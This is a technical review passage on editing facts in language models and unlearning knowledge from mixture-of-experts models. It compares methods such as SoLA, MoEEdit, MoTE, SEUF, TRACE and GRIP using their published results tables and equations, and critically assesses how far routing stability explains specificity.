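SoLA, the editor by Luo and colleagues that gives each edit its own LoRA adapter, leaves nothing in its routing to retrain. It takes its keys from the hidden state at the first edited layer, before any adapter has acted. The same question therefore produces the same vector however many edits follow, and its distance from its own key is always zero. No later key can be closer. This table shows what later edits can change in each design:

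| Editor | Stored edit | Key or cluster centre | Vector used for routing |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEMoE | Fixed | Fixed | Changes with the projection |
| MELO | Fixed | Cluster centres move | Fixed |
| SoLA | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed |

In principle, SoLA should never lose an edit when a user repeats the edited question word for word, unless a later edit uses the same question. Its measured advantage over MELO is small. On US Supreme Court documents, SoLA's accuracy after all the edits was 0.97 on edited data, compared with 0.96 for MELO and 0.89 for ELDER, whose edits share adapters. On ZsRE with T5-Small, the F1 scores were 0.73 for SoLA and 0.72 for both MELO and ELDER.

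One test on court documents is hard to reconcile with a guarantee that earlier edits are kept. With rank-10 adapters, every edit succeeded, but final accuracy on the edited dataset was only 0.71, compared with 0.95 at rank 4. Luo and colleagues blame overfitting at higher ranks. But an overfitted adapter should still give the right answer for the document it learned, so the final test may include documents that didn't have their own adapters.

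Fixed, separate adapters also let users undo a single edit by deleting its key. Luo and colleagues demonstrated this on five ZsRE questions. When they deleted the keys for four, the model returned to its original answers. For example, an edit had changed the date of the 1905 Tsetserleg earthquake from 20 February to 9 July, and deleting the key brought back 20 February. They kept the fifth key, and the model still gave the edited answer, Alan Rickman, to "Who acted in Blow Dry?"

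Five questions are very few, but the result follows from the design, because no adapter acts without a key within 0.01 of the input. But an edit can cover several prompts, each with its own key, and an engineer would have to delete all the keys to undo it. If someone has edited the same question twice, two keys lie at the same point, and deleting the newer one would bring back the older edit instead of the original answer. Deleting the old key before adding a new one should prevent this, if the engineer can find it, but Luo and colleagues don't test repeated revisions.

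LEMoE can't remove edits as precisely. Deleting an expert would remove all 200 edits in its group. Because LEMoE has no scope gate, questions about those edits would then go to another expert instead of the original model.

An edit is even harder to withdraw when it changes the model's own weights. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage*, made 100 edits to a model and then tried to reverse 50 of them, using only the edited model and the list of facts to reverse. Their method breaks the edited matrix into singular components, takes the largest ones, and learns which entries to shrink so that the model stops giving the new answers for the chosen facts.

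They checked whether the most likely next token matched the original model's for the reversed facts and the edited model's for the other 50. A perfect result would be 100 per cent in both columns:

| Model, editor and dataset | Reversed facts | Remaining edits |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, ROME, ZsRE | 95 | 93 |
| GPT2-XL, ROME, CounterFact | 96 | 74 |
| LLaMA3-8B, MEMIT, CounterFact | 59 | 55 |
| LLaMA3-8B, MEMIT, ZsRE | 47 | 49 |

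On LLaMA3-8B with MEMIT, the method failed to restore about half of the original answers and disturbed about half of the edits it should have kept. Editing the chosen facts back worked better on CounterFact, where it restored the same 59 per cent and preserved 77 per cent of the remaining edits. Jiang and colleagues' task is harder than SoLA's because they assume the original weights and the full editing history are no longer available. An engineer who has both could return to the original model and repeat only the edits worth keeping.

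## Editing models that are already built from experts

Most of the editors described so far add experts to a model that has none, but many recent models already contain them. Qwen3-30B-A3B, which Alibaba released in 2025, has 128 experts in each layer and uses eight of them for each token. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B has 32 and uses four. An engineer could attach a bypass such as MEMoE to these models too, or edit the experts' own weights. Editing the weights adds no parameters, but it leaves no frozen original for a scope gate to use on inputs unrelated to the edit.

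### What changes when the experts come with the model

MEMoE trains its router together with the edits, so the router can learn which expert holds which edit. The routers of a native mixture-of-experts model learned during pretraining to help predict text, and an editing method has to work with how they already route inputs. The eight experts that process a question about Watts Humphrey's employer also process many unrelated inputs, and a paraphrase of the question may go to a slightly different set of eight.

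The selected experts produce the layer's output together:

$$v=\sum_{n\in S}g_n\,W_n\,k_n$$

Here $S$ is the set of experts the router picks, $g_n$ is the share of expert $n$, $k_n$ is the key this expert computes from the input, and $W_n$ is the matrix that returns the value stored under that key. Suppose two experts have shares of 0.7 and 0.3, and an edit has to move the output by one unit. Changing only the second expert would require moving its output by 3.3 units, which could badly disturb the model's outputs for other inputs that rely on that expert. The smallest joint change, measured by the sum of squares, moves the first expert's output by 1.2 units and the second's by 0.5.

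An edit also affects the routers in later layers, because they read a hidden state that the edited layer has changed. If $\delta u$ is the change in a router's input, its weights change by approximately

$$\delta g\approx J\,E^{\top}\delta u$$

The columns of $E$ are the vectors that the router compares with its input, one per expert, and $J$ converts changes in score into changes in weight. A change to the input at right angles to all these vectors does not affect the router. Any other change can alter the selection, especially where two experts score almost the same. If the eighth-ranked expert scores 1.02 and the ninth 1.00, a relative shift of 0.03 is enough to swap them. The new expert then changes the input to the next layer, which can cause more swaps there.

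Researchers measure this routing shift with routing similarity, which is the number of experts picked both before and after the edit divided by the number picked at either time. If seven of eight experts stay the same, the similarity is 7/9, or 78 per cent. If only four do, it is 4/12, or 33 per cent.

### MoEEdit

Gu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MoEEdit*, extend MEMIT's approach to these models. For each edit $i$, their editor first searches for a layer output $v_i$ that would make the frozen model give the new answer. It then looks for a change $\Delta_n$ to each expert's matrix that minimises

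$$\sum_{i\in\mathcal{E}}\Big\|\sum_n g_{i,n}(W_n+\Delta_n)k_{i,n}-v_i\Big\|^2+\sum_{i\in\mathcal{P}}\Big\|\sum_n g_{i,n}\Delta_nk_{i,n}\Big\|^2+\lambda\sum_n\|\Delta_n\|^2$$

As in MEMIT, the first term makes the edits in $\mathcal{E}$ and the second protects a set of other inputs, $\mathcal{P}$. The third keeps all the changes small.

MoEEdit replaces the second term with a stricter rule. For each expert, it collects the keys that ordinary text produces and confines every change to directions in which those keys hardly vary. SAME restricts its router updates similarly. MoEEdit applies the restriction with a projection matrix $P_n$, so that $\Delta_n=\hat\Delta_nP_n$. For example, if all the protected keys lie along $(1,0)$, the projection turns an edit's key $(3,4)$ into $(0,4)$. The edit can then use only the second coordinate, so an input with the key $(1,0)$ gets the same output as before.

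In practice, the protection is approximate. Gu and colleagues estimate the directions from 100,000 samples. With eight of 128 experts active, an average expert would process about 6,250 samples, which probably leaves few directions completely unused. The editor therefore also accepts directions along which the keys vary only slightly (those with an eigenvalue below 0.02).

The projection also tries to keep the layer's whole output unchanged on ordinary inputs, which is more than stable routing requires, because only the part of a change that overlaps with the router's vectors can affect routing. If the whole output stays the same, later routing and the final answer do too. A good specificity score for MoEEdit is therefore weak evidence that stable routing protects the answers, since the projection protects both the routing and the answers directly.

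Solving for all the experts at once looks expensive. If each key has $d$ entries, 128 experts produce a system with $128d$ unknowns per output dimension, and the cost of solving it grows with the cube of its size. MoEEdit instead uses block coordinate descent, which solves for one expert while holding the others fixed, then moves on to the next in random order. With the other experts fixed, the best change for expert $n$ is

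$$\hat\Delta_n=\Big(\sum_i g_{i,n}\,r_i\,\tilde k_{i,n}^{\top}\Big)\Big(\sum_i g_{i,n}^2\,\tilde k_{i,n}\tilde k_{i,n}^{\top}+\lambda I\Big)^{-1}$$

where $r_i$ is the part of the target that the other experts don't supply and $\tilde k_{i,n}=P_nk_{i,n}$ is the projected key. Solving 128 systems of size $d$ takes about 16,000 times less work than solving one of size $128d$. Several passes are necessary because each expert's best change depends on the others. Gu and colleagues found that between six and ten passes gave most of the benefit, although they used only four for Qwen3-30B-A3B in the main tests.

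They made 1,000 edits in sequential batches of 50. These are the CounterFact results, in per cent. UnKE is an editor designed for longer, unstructured texts.

| Editor | Qwen3: reliability | Generality | Specificity | GPT-OSS: reliability | Generality | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 13.30 | 15.10 | 84.45 | 11.80 | 14.70 | 84.53 |
| Fine-tuning | 80.70 | 63.95 | 41.44 | 83.40 | 58.40 | 55.72 |
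| FT-L | 82.40 | 22.75 | 71.48 | 73.80 | 43.10 | 59.75 |
| AdaLoRA | 51.90 | 49.75 | 48.10 | 62.40 | 55.00 | 43.65 |
| UnKE | 89.30 | 82.85 | 48.15 | 78.00 | 44.40 | 73.91 |
| MoEEdit | 99.30 | 94.10 | 80.97 | 95.90 | 44.10 | 81.09 |

MoEEdit lost only about 3.5 points of specificity on each model. Its generality on GPT-OSS-20B was poor, at 14 points below plain fine-tuning, though Gu and colleagues call this gap slight. All these scores only compare the probability of the new answer with that of the old one, so an edit can count as successful even if the model would output neither.

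On ZsRE, MoEEdit's reliability was 84.47 on Qwen3-30B-A3B and 81.68 on GPT-OSS-20B, while no baseline reached 50 on either. The specificity scores are harder to use. The unedited Qwen3 model scored 40.91 and the edited one 42.82, so the test evidently measures accuracy against an answer key rather than agreement with the original model. Liu and colleagues found the same weakness in other locality tests.

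The baselines may also be weaker than necessary. AdaLoRA's reliability on ZsRE with Qwen3 was 3.66, but Yang and colleagues raised it to over 90 on an ordinary model just by training AdaLoRA properly. Gu and colleagues did not include a version of MEMIT adapted to experts, which would have been the closest competitor.

### A single solution for all experts

Maksimov, Aletov and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Knowledge Editing for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs via Tensor-Structured Updates*, show that the large system is less of an obstacle than it looks. A batch of 50 edits gives only 50 conditions to satisfy, however many experts there are. Let $\Psi$ be a matrix with one column per edit, in which each column stacks the keys of all the experts, multiplied by their shares. Let $R$ hold the differences between the target outputs and the current ones. A standard identity named after Woodbury then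 gives the exact solution, without the projection, as

$$\Delta=R\,(\Psi^{\top}\Psi+\lambda I)^{-1}\,\Psi^{\top}$$

The only matrix to invert is 50 by 50, for 32 experts or for 256.

Their editor, MoTE, also restricts the form of the solution. The experts' matrices in a layer form a three-dimensional array, or tensor, whose dimensions are the expert, the output and the key. A Tucker decomposition approximates such an array with a small core and one matrix for each dimension. MoTE computes these matrices once from the original weights and holds them fixed, so that an edit can change only the core:

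$$\Delta W_n=U_{out}\Big(\sum_a U_e[n,a]\,G_a\Big)U_{in}^{\top}P_n$$

The matrices $G_a$ make up the core. Each expert's update mixes these matrices in proportions given by $U_e$, then projects the result in the same way as MoEEdit. Maksimov and colleagues argue that experts share structure from their joint pretraining and that an update should be consistent with that structure.

MoEEdit solves a new problem at each of the five layers it edits in Qwen3-30B-A3B, layers 3 to 7. MoTE saves most of its time by solving only for layer 7 and reusing the resulting core in layers 6, 5, 4 and 3, at a half, a third, a quarter and a fifth of its strength. The next table compares the two editors with simpler versions that also reuse the layer 7 solution but don't use Tucker decomposition. All made 1,000 CounterFact edits to Qwen3-30B-A3B, and the times leave out the search for target outputs.

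| Version | Reliability | Generality | Specificity | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoEEdit | 97.90 | 86.50 | 83.45 | 477 |
| MoEEdit's solver with the shortcut | 83.53 | 69.80 | 83.58 | 105 |
| Exact solution with the shortcut | 94.80 | 69.65 | 83.70 | 82 |
| MoTE | 97.00 | 82.60 | 79.57 | 77 |

MoTE is six times as fast as MoEEdit, but the exact solution with the shortcut is nearly as fast as MoTE, so the decomposition contributes little to the speed. The decomposition raised generality by 13 points and lowered specificity by four. On Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which has 256 experts per layer, it raised generality by 14 points and lowered specificity by six. On GPT-OSS-20B, it lowered generality by three points and left specificity unchanged.

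The formula may explain the trade-off on the Qwen models. Without the decomposition, an expert that none of the edits in a batch use has only zeros in $\Psi$, so it doesn't change. With the decomposition, such an expert generally gets some mixture of the shared matrices. The edit can then still partly affect the answer to a paraphrase that is routed to different experts, but it can also affect the answer to an unrelated question. Maksimov and colleagues don't examine this explanation.

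The shortcut has little theoretical support. Experts are numbered arbitrarily, so expert 5 in layer 3 has no special relation to expert 5 in layer 7. The coordinates of MoTE's core also depend on matrices computed separately for each layer, so there is no clear reason why a solution for layer 7 should suit layer 3. The edits may work mainly because layer 7 gets the full update. Editing layer 7 alone would show whether the copies help, do nothing or do harm.

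The projection, by contrast, is essential to MoTE. Without it, reliability, generality and specificity were all about 50 per cent on all three models, which is what random guessing would produce, since each CounterFact score compares two answers.

### Stable routing and unchanged answers

Both papers measured routing similarity on Qwen3-30B-A3B after 1,000 CounterFact edits. The percentages below are for preserved inputs, which are 1,000 unedited CounterFact examples.

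| Editor | Layers 11–20 | Layers 21–30 | Layers 31–40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdaLoRA | 16.38 | 23.84 | 26.60 |
| Fine-tuning | 24.72 | 27.45 | 30.97 |
| FT-L | 48.80 | 50.17 | 53.45 |
| UnKE | 49.90 | 41.91 | 43.84 |
| MoTE | 67.41 | 69.83 | 66.46 |
| MoEEdit without projection | 73.59 | 73.08 | 73.50 |
| MoEEdit | 87.02 | 88.55 | 90.22 |

By these figures, fine-tuning replaced about five of the eight experts for a typical token in layers 11 to 20, while MoTE replaced one or two and MoEEdit replaced fewer than one.

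The projection raised MoEEdit's similarity by 13 to 17 points, but even without it, MoEEdit disturbed routing far less than fine-tuning did and slightly less than MoTE, which has a projection. Most of MoEEdit's advantage over fine-tuning must therefore come from other parts of the method, perhaps the penalty on large changes. Maksimov and colleagues attribute MoTE's lower similarity to the Tucker decomposition, which restricts the form of its updates. The copied updates in layers 3 to 6 could also contribute.

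Testing whether stable routing goes with specificity requires measuring both on the same kind of edit. For fine-tuning, FT-L and AdaLoRA on this model, Gu and colleagues edited different layers in the two tests, so each method's two scores can't be compared. UnKE, MoTE and MoEEdit edited the same layers in both tests. UnKE had a routing similarity of about 50 and a specificity of 48, MoTE had 67 and 80, and MoEEdit had 87 and 81. MoTE scored much higher than UnKE on both measures, but MoEEdit scored 20 points higher than MoTE on similarity and only 1.4 points higher on specificity. In Maksimov and colleagues' own run, MoEEdit had a specificity of 83.45, which widens its lead over MoTE to 3.9 points.

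Their other two models also show how loosely the measures are connected:

| Model | Editor | Routing similarity, earliest layers measured | CounterFact specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | MoEEdit | 78.00 | 80.93 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | MoTE | 72.38 | 81.85 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | MoEEdit | 79.50 | 77.99 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | MoTE | 74.02 | 75.33 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | FT-L | 63.48 | 73.62 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | UnKE | 59.89 | 52.10 |

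On GPT-OSS-20B, the editor with less stable routing had slightly better specificity. On Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, FT-L and UnKE were within four points on routing stability, but FT-L's specificity was more than 21 points higher. FT-L's edits generalised to paraphrases far less well than UnKE's, with a generality of 26.81 against 74.77, so FT-L may have preserved neighbouring answers by changing less.

Severe routing shift and poor specificity tend to occur together, but in these results they are almost unrelated when routing similarity is above about 65. The way they are measured may be part of the reason. Routing similarity gives an expert with a share of 0.02 the same weight as one with a share of 0.5, and Gu and colleagues point out that small disturbances mostly swap the experts with low shares. CounterFact specificity also misses many changes, so comparing output probabilities before and after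 the edit, as Liu and colleagues propose, would better test whether moderate routing shift does harm.

### Forgetting by taking another route

Unlearning is an edit that removes knowledge, such as hazardous information or the text of a copyrighted book, without replacing it. The edited model should fail on a forget set and perform as before on everything else. In a mixture-of-experts model, unlearning can easily appear to succeed without removing the knowledge. Training can change the router so that it sends questions about the unwanted topic to experts that lack the knowledge, leaving the experts that hold it unchanged.

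Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SEUF*, found signs of this in Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which have about 15 billion parameters each and use fewer than three billion per token. They used gradient ascent, which trains a model to make the unwanted text less likely. They then tested it on four-option questions about hazardous topics, where guessing scores 25 per cent, and on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge in the same format. These are the results for Qwen1.5-MoE:

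| Parts trained | Hazardous-topic questions | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.9 | 59.8 |
| Experts and routers | 29.5 | 33.9 |
| Experts only | 25.4 | 32.4 |
| Routers only | 25.3 | 29.8 |

Training only the routers reduced the model's accuracy to chance, although every expert kept its original weights. A low score on the forget set therefore does not prove that the knowledge is gone. The loss of general knowledge was also severe in all three cases.

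Freezing the routers didn't help, because changing the experts in one layer alters the next router's input. As unlearning continued, the routers selected fewer of the experts the model had originally used for the forget set. Zhuang and colleagues argue that unlearning then damages experts that never held the unwanted knowledge, and that this damage causes the collapse in general ability.

Within a layer, a few experts handle most of the tokens on a narrow topic (about six to nine of 64 in DeepSeek-V2-Lite). The unlearning method SEUF averages each expert's routing share over the forget set, then trains only the expert with the highest average, together with its router. An anchor loss trains the router to keep selecting that expert. Adding SEUF to gradient ascent on Qwen1.5-MoE raised MMLU from 33.9 to 50.1, while the score on hazardous topics hardly changed (29.5 and 29.9). SEUF trained 0.06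 per cent of the model's parameters.

The anchor loss seems to matter little. In a test on DeepSeek-V2-Lite, MMLU was 54.4 without it and 54.9 with the best setting, so nearly all of the benefit apparently comes from restricting training to one expert. The choice of expert may also matter less than the method implies. With RMU, which scrambles the model's internal representation of the unwanted topic, training a randomly chosen expert in DeepSeek-V2-Lite lowered the score on hazardous topics to 27.2, compared with 28.6 for the expert SEUF selected, and MMLU was only two points lower. On Qwen1.5-MoE, however, the random expert left the score at 35.1, well above the 25.4 for SEUF's choice. All these results come from single runs.

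### Whether one expert is enough

Zhuang and colleagues also varied how many experts they trained, each time comparing models that had forgotten about equally. These are the MMLU scores after gradient ascent:

| Experts trained | DeepSeek-V2-Lite, hazardous topics | Qwen1.5-MoE, facts about celebrities |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.5 | 59.8 |
| 1 | 51.0 | 57.1 |
| 3 in one layer | – | 37.0 |
| 6 in one layer | 46.5 | 25.7 |
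| 3 in different layers | 28.5 | 42.2 |
| 6 in different layers | 25.7 | 38.7 |

One expert was best in both cases. The paper suggests that changes spread across layers disrupt the model more because they affect several levels of processing, but this fits only the DeepSeek results. On Qwen1.5-MoE, changing six experts in one layer did more damage than changing six in different layers.

Gradient ascent has no term that protects other knowledge, so the finding may not apply to methods that have one. In *Routing-Aware Expert Calibration for Machine Unlearning in Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, Xie, Lin and colleagues (2026) reached a different conclusion using a loss that also trains on text the model should retain. Their method, TRACE, selects every expert that is used unusually often on the forget set. The cutoff is the upper quartile of usage plus 1.5 times the interquartile range, a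 common rule for spotting outliers.

TRACE also corrects an imbalance in how strongly training protects each expert. If $p^f$ and $p^r$ are the shares of forget and retain tokens that use an expert, its gradient is

$$-p^f\,\bar g^f+\lambda\,p^r\,\bar g^r$$

where $\bar g^f$ and $\bar g^r$ are the average gradients from the tokens that reach it. Suppose 30 per cent of forget tokens use an expert but only 3 per cent of retain tokens do. The pressure to forget then has ten times the weight of the protection when $\lambda=1$. Raising $\lambda$ for the whole model would also restrain experts that already have enough protection. TRACE instead gives more weight to the retain tokens that use the neglected experts.

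These are the results on hazardous topics, where the forgetting score is the average over cybersecurity and biology questions:

| Method | Qwen1.5-MoE: forgetting | MMLU | DeepSeek-V2-Lite: forgetting | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 53.9 | 59.5 | 49.0 | 56.7 |
| All parameters | 25.6 | 23.0 | 31.3 | 37.2 |
| SEUF, one expert | 26.1 | 49.2 | 28.3 | 45.5 |
| TRACE's experts, equal token weights | 26.6 | 57.3 | 24.9 | 53.4 |
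| Full TRACE | 27.1 | 58.2 | 26.4 | 55.4 |

Training several well-chosen experts preserved more general knowledge than training one, and the choice of experts contributed far more than the token weights. But the token weights contributed more when Xie and colleagues removed knowledge of the Harry Potter books from Qwen3-30B-A3B. The score on related knowledge that the model should keep was 55.5 for SEUF, 55.2 for TRACE's experts with equal weights and 66.0 for full TRACE. The last score is above the original model's 62.5 because training on the retain text taught the model something new, so it is hard to interpret as a measure of preservation.

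### Knowledge left in the original experts

In *GRIP*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), whose team overlaps with MoEEdit's, tested whether unwanted knowledge survives unlearning. They unlearned hazardous knowledge from Qwen3-30B-A3B, then made the model use the experts it would have selected before unlearning. Some of the supposedly forgotten answers came back. This happened most after ordinary unlearning, somewhat less after SEUF, and least after their own method. Even in the worst case the model still got most of the questions wrong, so rerouting had hidden only part of the hazardous knowledge.

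GRIP restricts the router and lets all the experts change. If a retained input $x$ uses expert $j$, an update to that expert's row of router weights must leave its score on $x$ unchanged. If $x$ does not use expert $j$, the score may rise, but not enough to bring the expert into the top eight. For example, if the lowest-scoring selected expert has 1.0 and expert $j$ has 0.4, the score can rise by just under 0.6. Another version, which needs less computation, lets the routers change during unlearning and then adjusts each one to restore its original scores as closely as possible. Neither version guarantees the original routing, because the first applies its rule to one batch at a time and the second may not restore the scores exactly.

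Zhu and colleagues then separated the effects of the two differences between GRIP and SEUF, the router constraint and the number of trainable experts. A soft constraint penalises changes to the router, while a hard one forbids changes that would alter the routing of retained inputs. They tested each constraint with one trainable expert and with all the experts that the forget set activates. The last column gives the rise in accuracy on hazardous topics when the model used its original experts again.

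| Router constraint | Experts trained | Retained accuracy | Routing similarity | Recovered knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft | One (SEUF) | 58 | 89 | 8 |
| Soft | All in use | 47 | 88 | 7 |
| Hard | One | 60 | 96 | 7 |
| Hard | All in use (GRIP) | 65 | 96 | 3 |

With a hard constraint, training all the experts preserved more general knowledge and removed more of the unwanted knowledge than training one. With a soft constraint, training all of them lowered retained accuracy by 11 points. Training one expert therefore seems to be enough to get a low test score but not to remove the unwanted knowledge thoroughly, and training more is safe only if something else limits the side effects.

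Zhu and colleagues attribute the 11-point loss to routing drift, but routing similarity was almost the same in both soft versions (89 and 88). In another experiment, they removed news articles with a gradient-difference loss and then corrected the routers. Routing similarity on retained inputs was 100 per cent, but the model scored only 9.4 on knowledge it should have kept. An ordinary model without experts scored 44.6 on the same benchmark after unlearning with a different method. Changes to the experts can evidently severely damage a model even when routing is unchanged.

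Freezing the routers is a poor way to stabilise routing. It raised routing similarity only from 43 to 57 per cent, and retained accuracy was 32 per cent, slightly lower than the 35 per cent without any constraint. This agrees with Zhuang and colleagues' finding that routing shifts even when the router's weights are fixed.

### How many experts the model has

These experiments vary how many experts an edit may change, not how many the model contains. Gu and colleagues did vary the total number, from a few experts to 128, but only on synthetic data to time their solver. The exact method they compared it with became impractical beyond about 60 experts.

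The nearest thing to a test of specificity is Maksimov and colleagues' comparison of three models, with 1,000 CounterFact edits to each:

| Model | Experts per layer | Unedited specificity | Loss with MoEEdit | Loss with MoTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 32 | 84.53 | 3.6 | 2.7 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 128 | 84.45 | 1.0 | 4.9 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 256 | 85.93 | 7.9 | 10.6 |

The losses were largest in the model with the most experts, but with MoEEdit they were smallest in the one with 128. The models also differ in size, training data and the number of experts active per token, and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has an additional shared expert that processes every token. Maksimov and colleagues also halved the number of MoEEdit's solver passes on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B because it has twice as many experts, so part of its loss may come from a less accurate solution.

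None of these studies varies only the number of experts in a native model. Doing so would require pretraining several models on the same data, with the same total and active parameters divided among different numbers of experts. Splitting a layer into more experts would also make each one smaller and change what the routers learn, so even that experiment would measure both the effect of the count and the effect of dividing knowledge differently.
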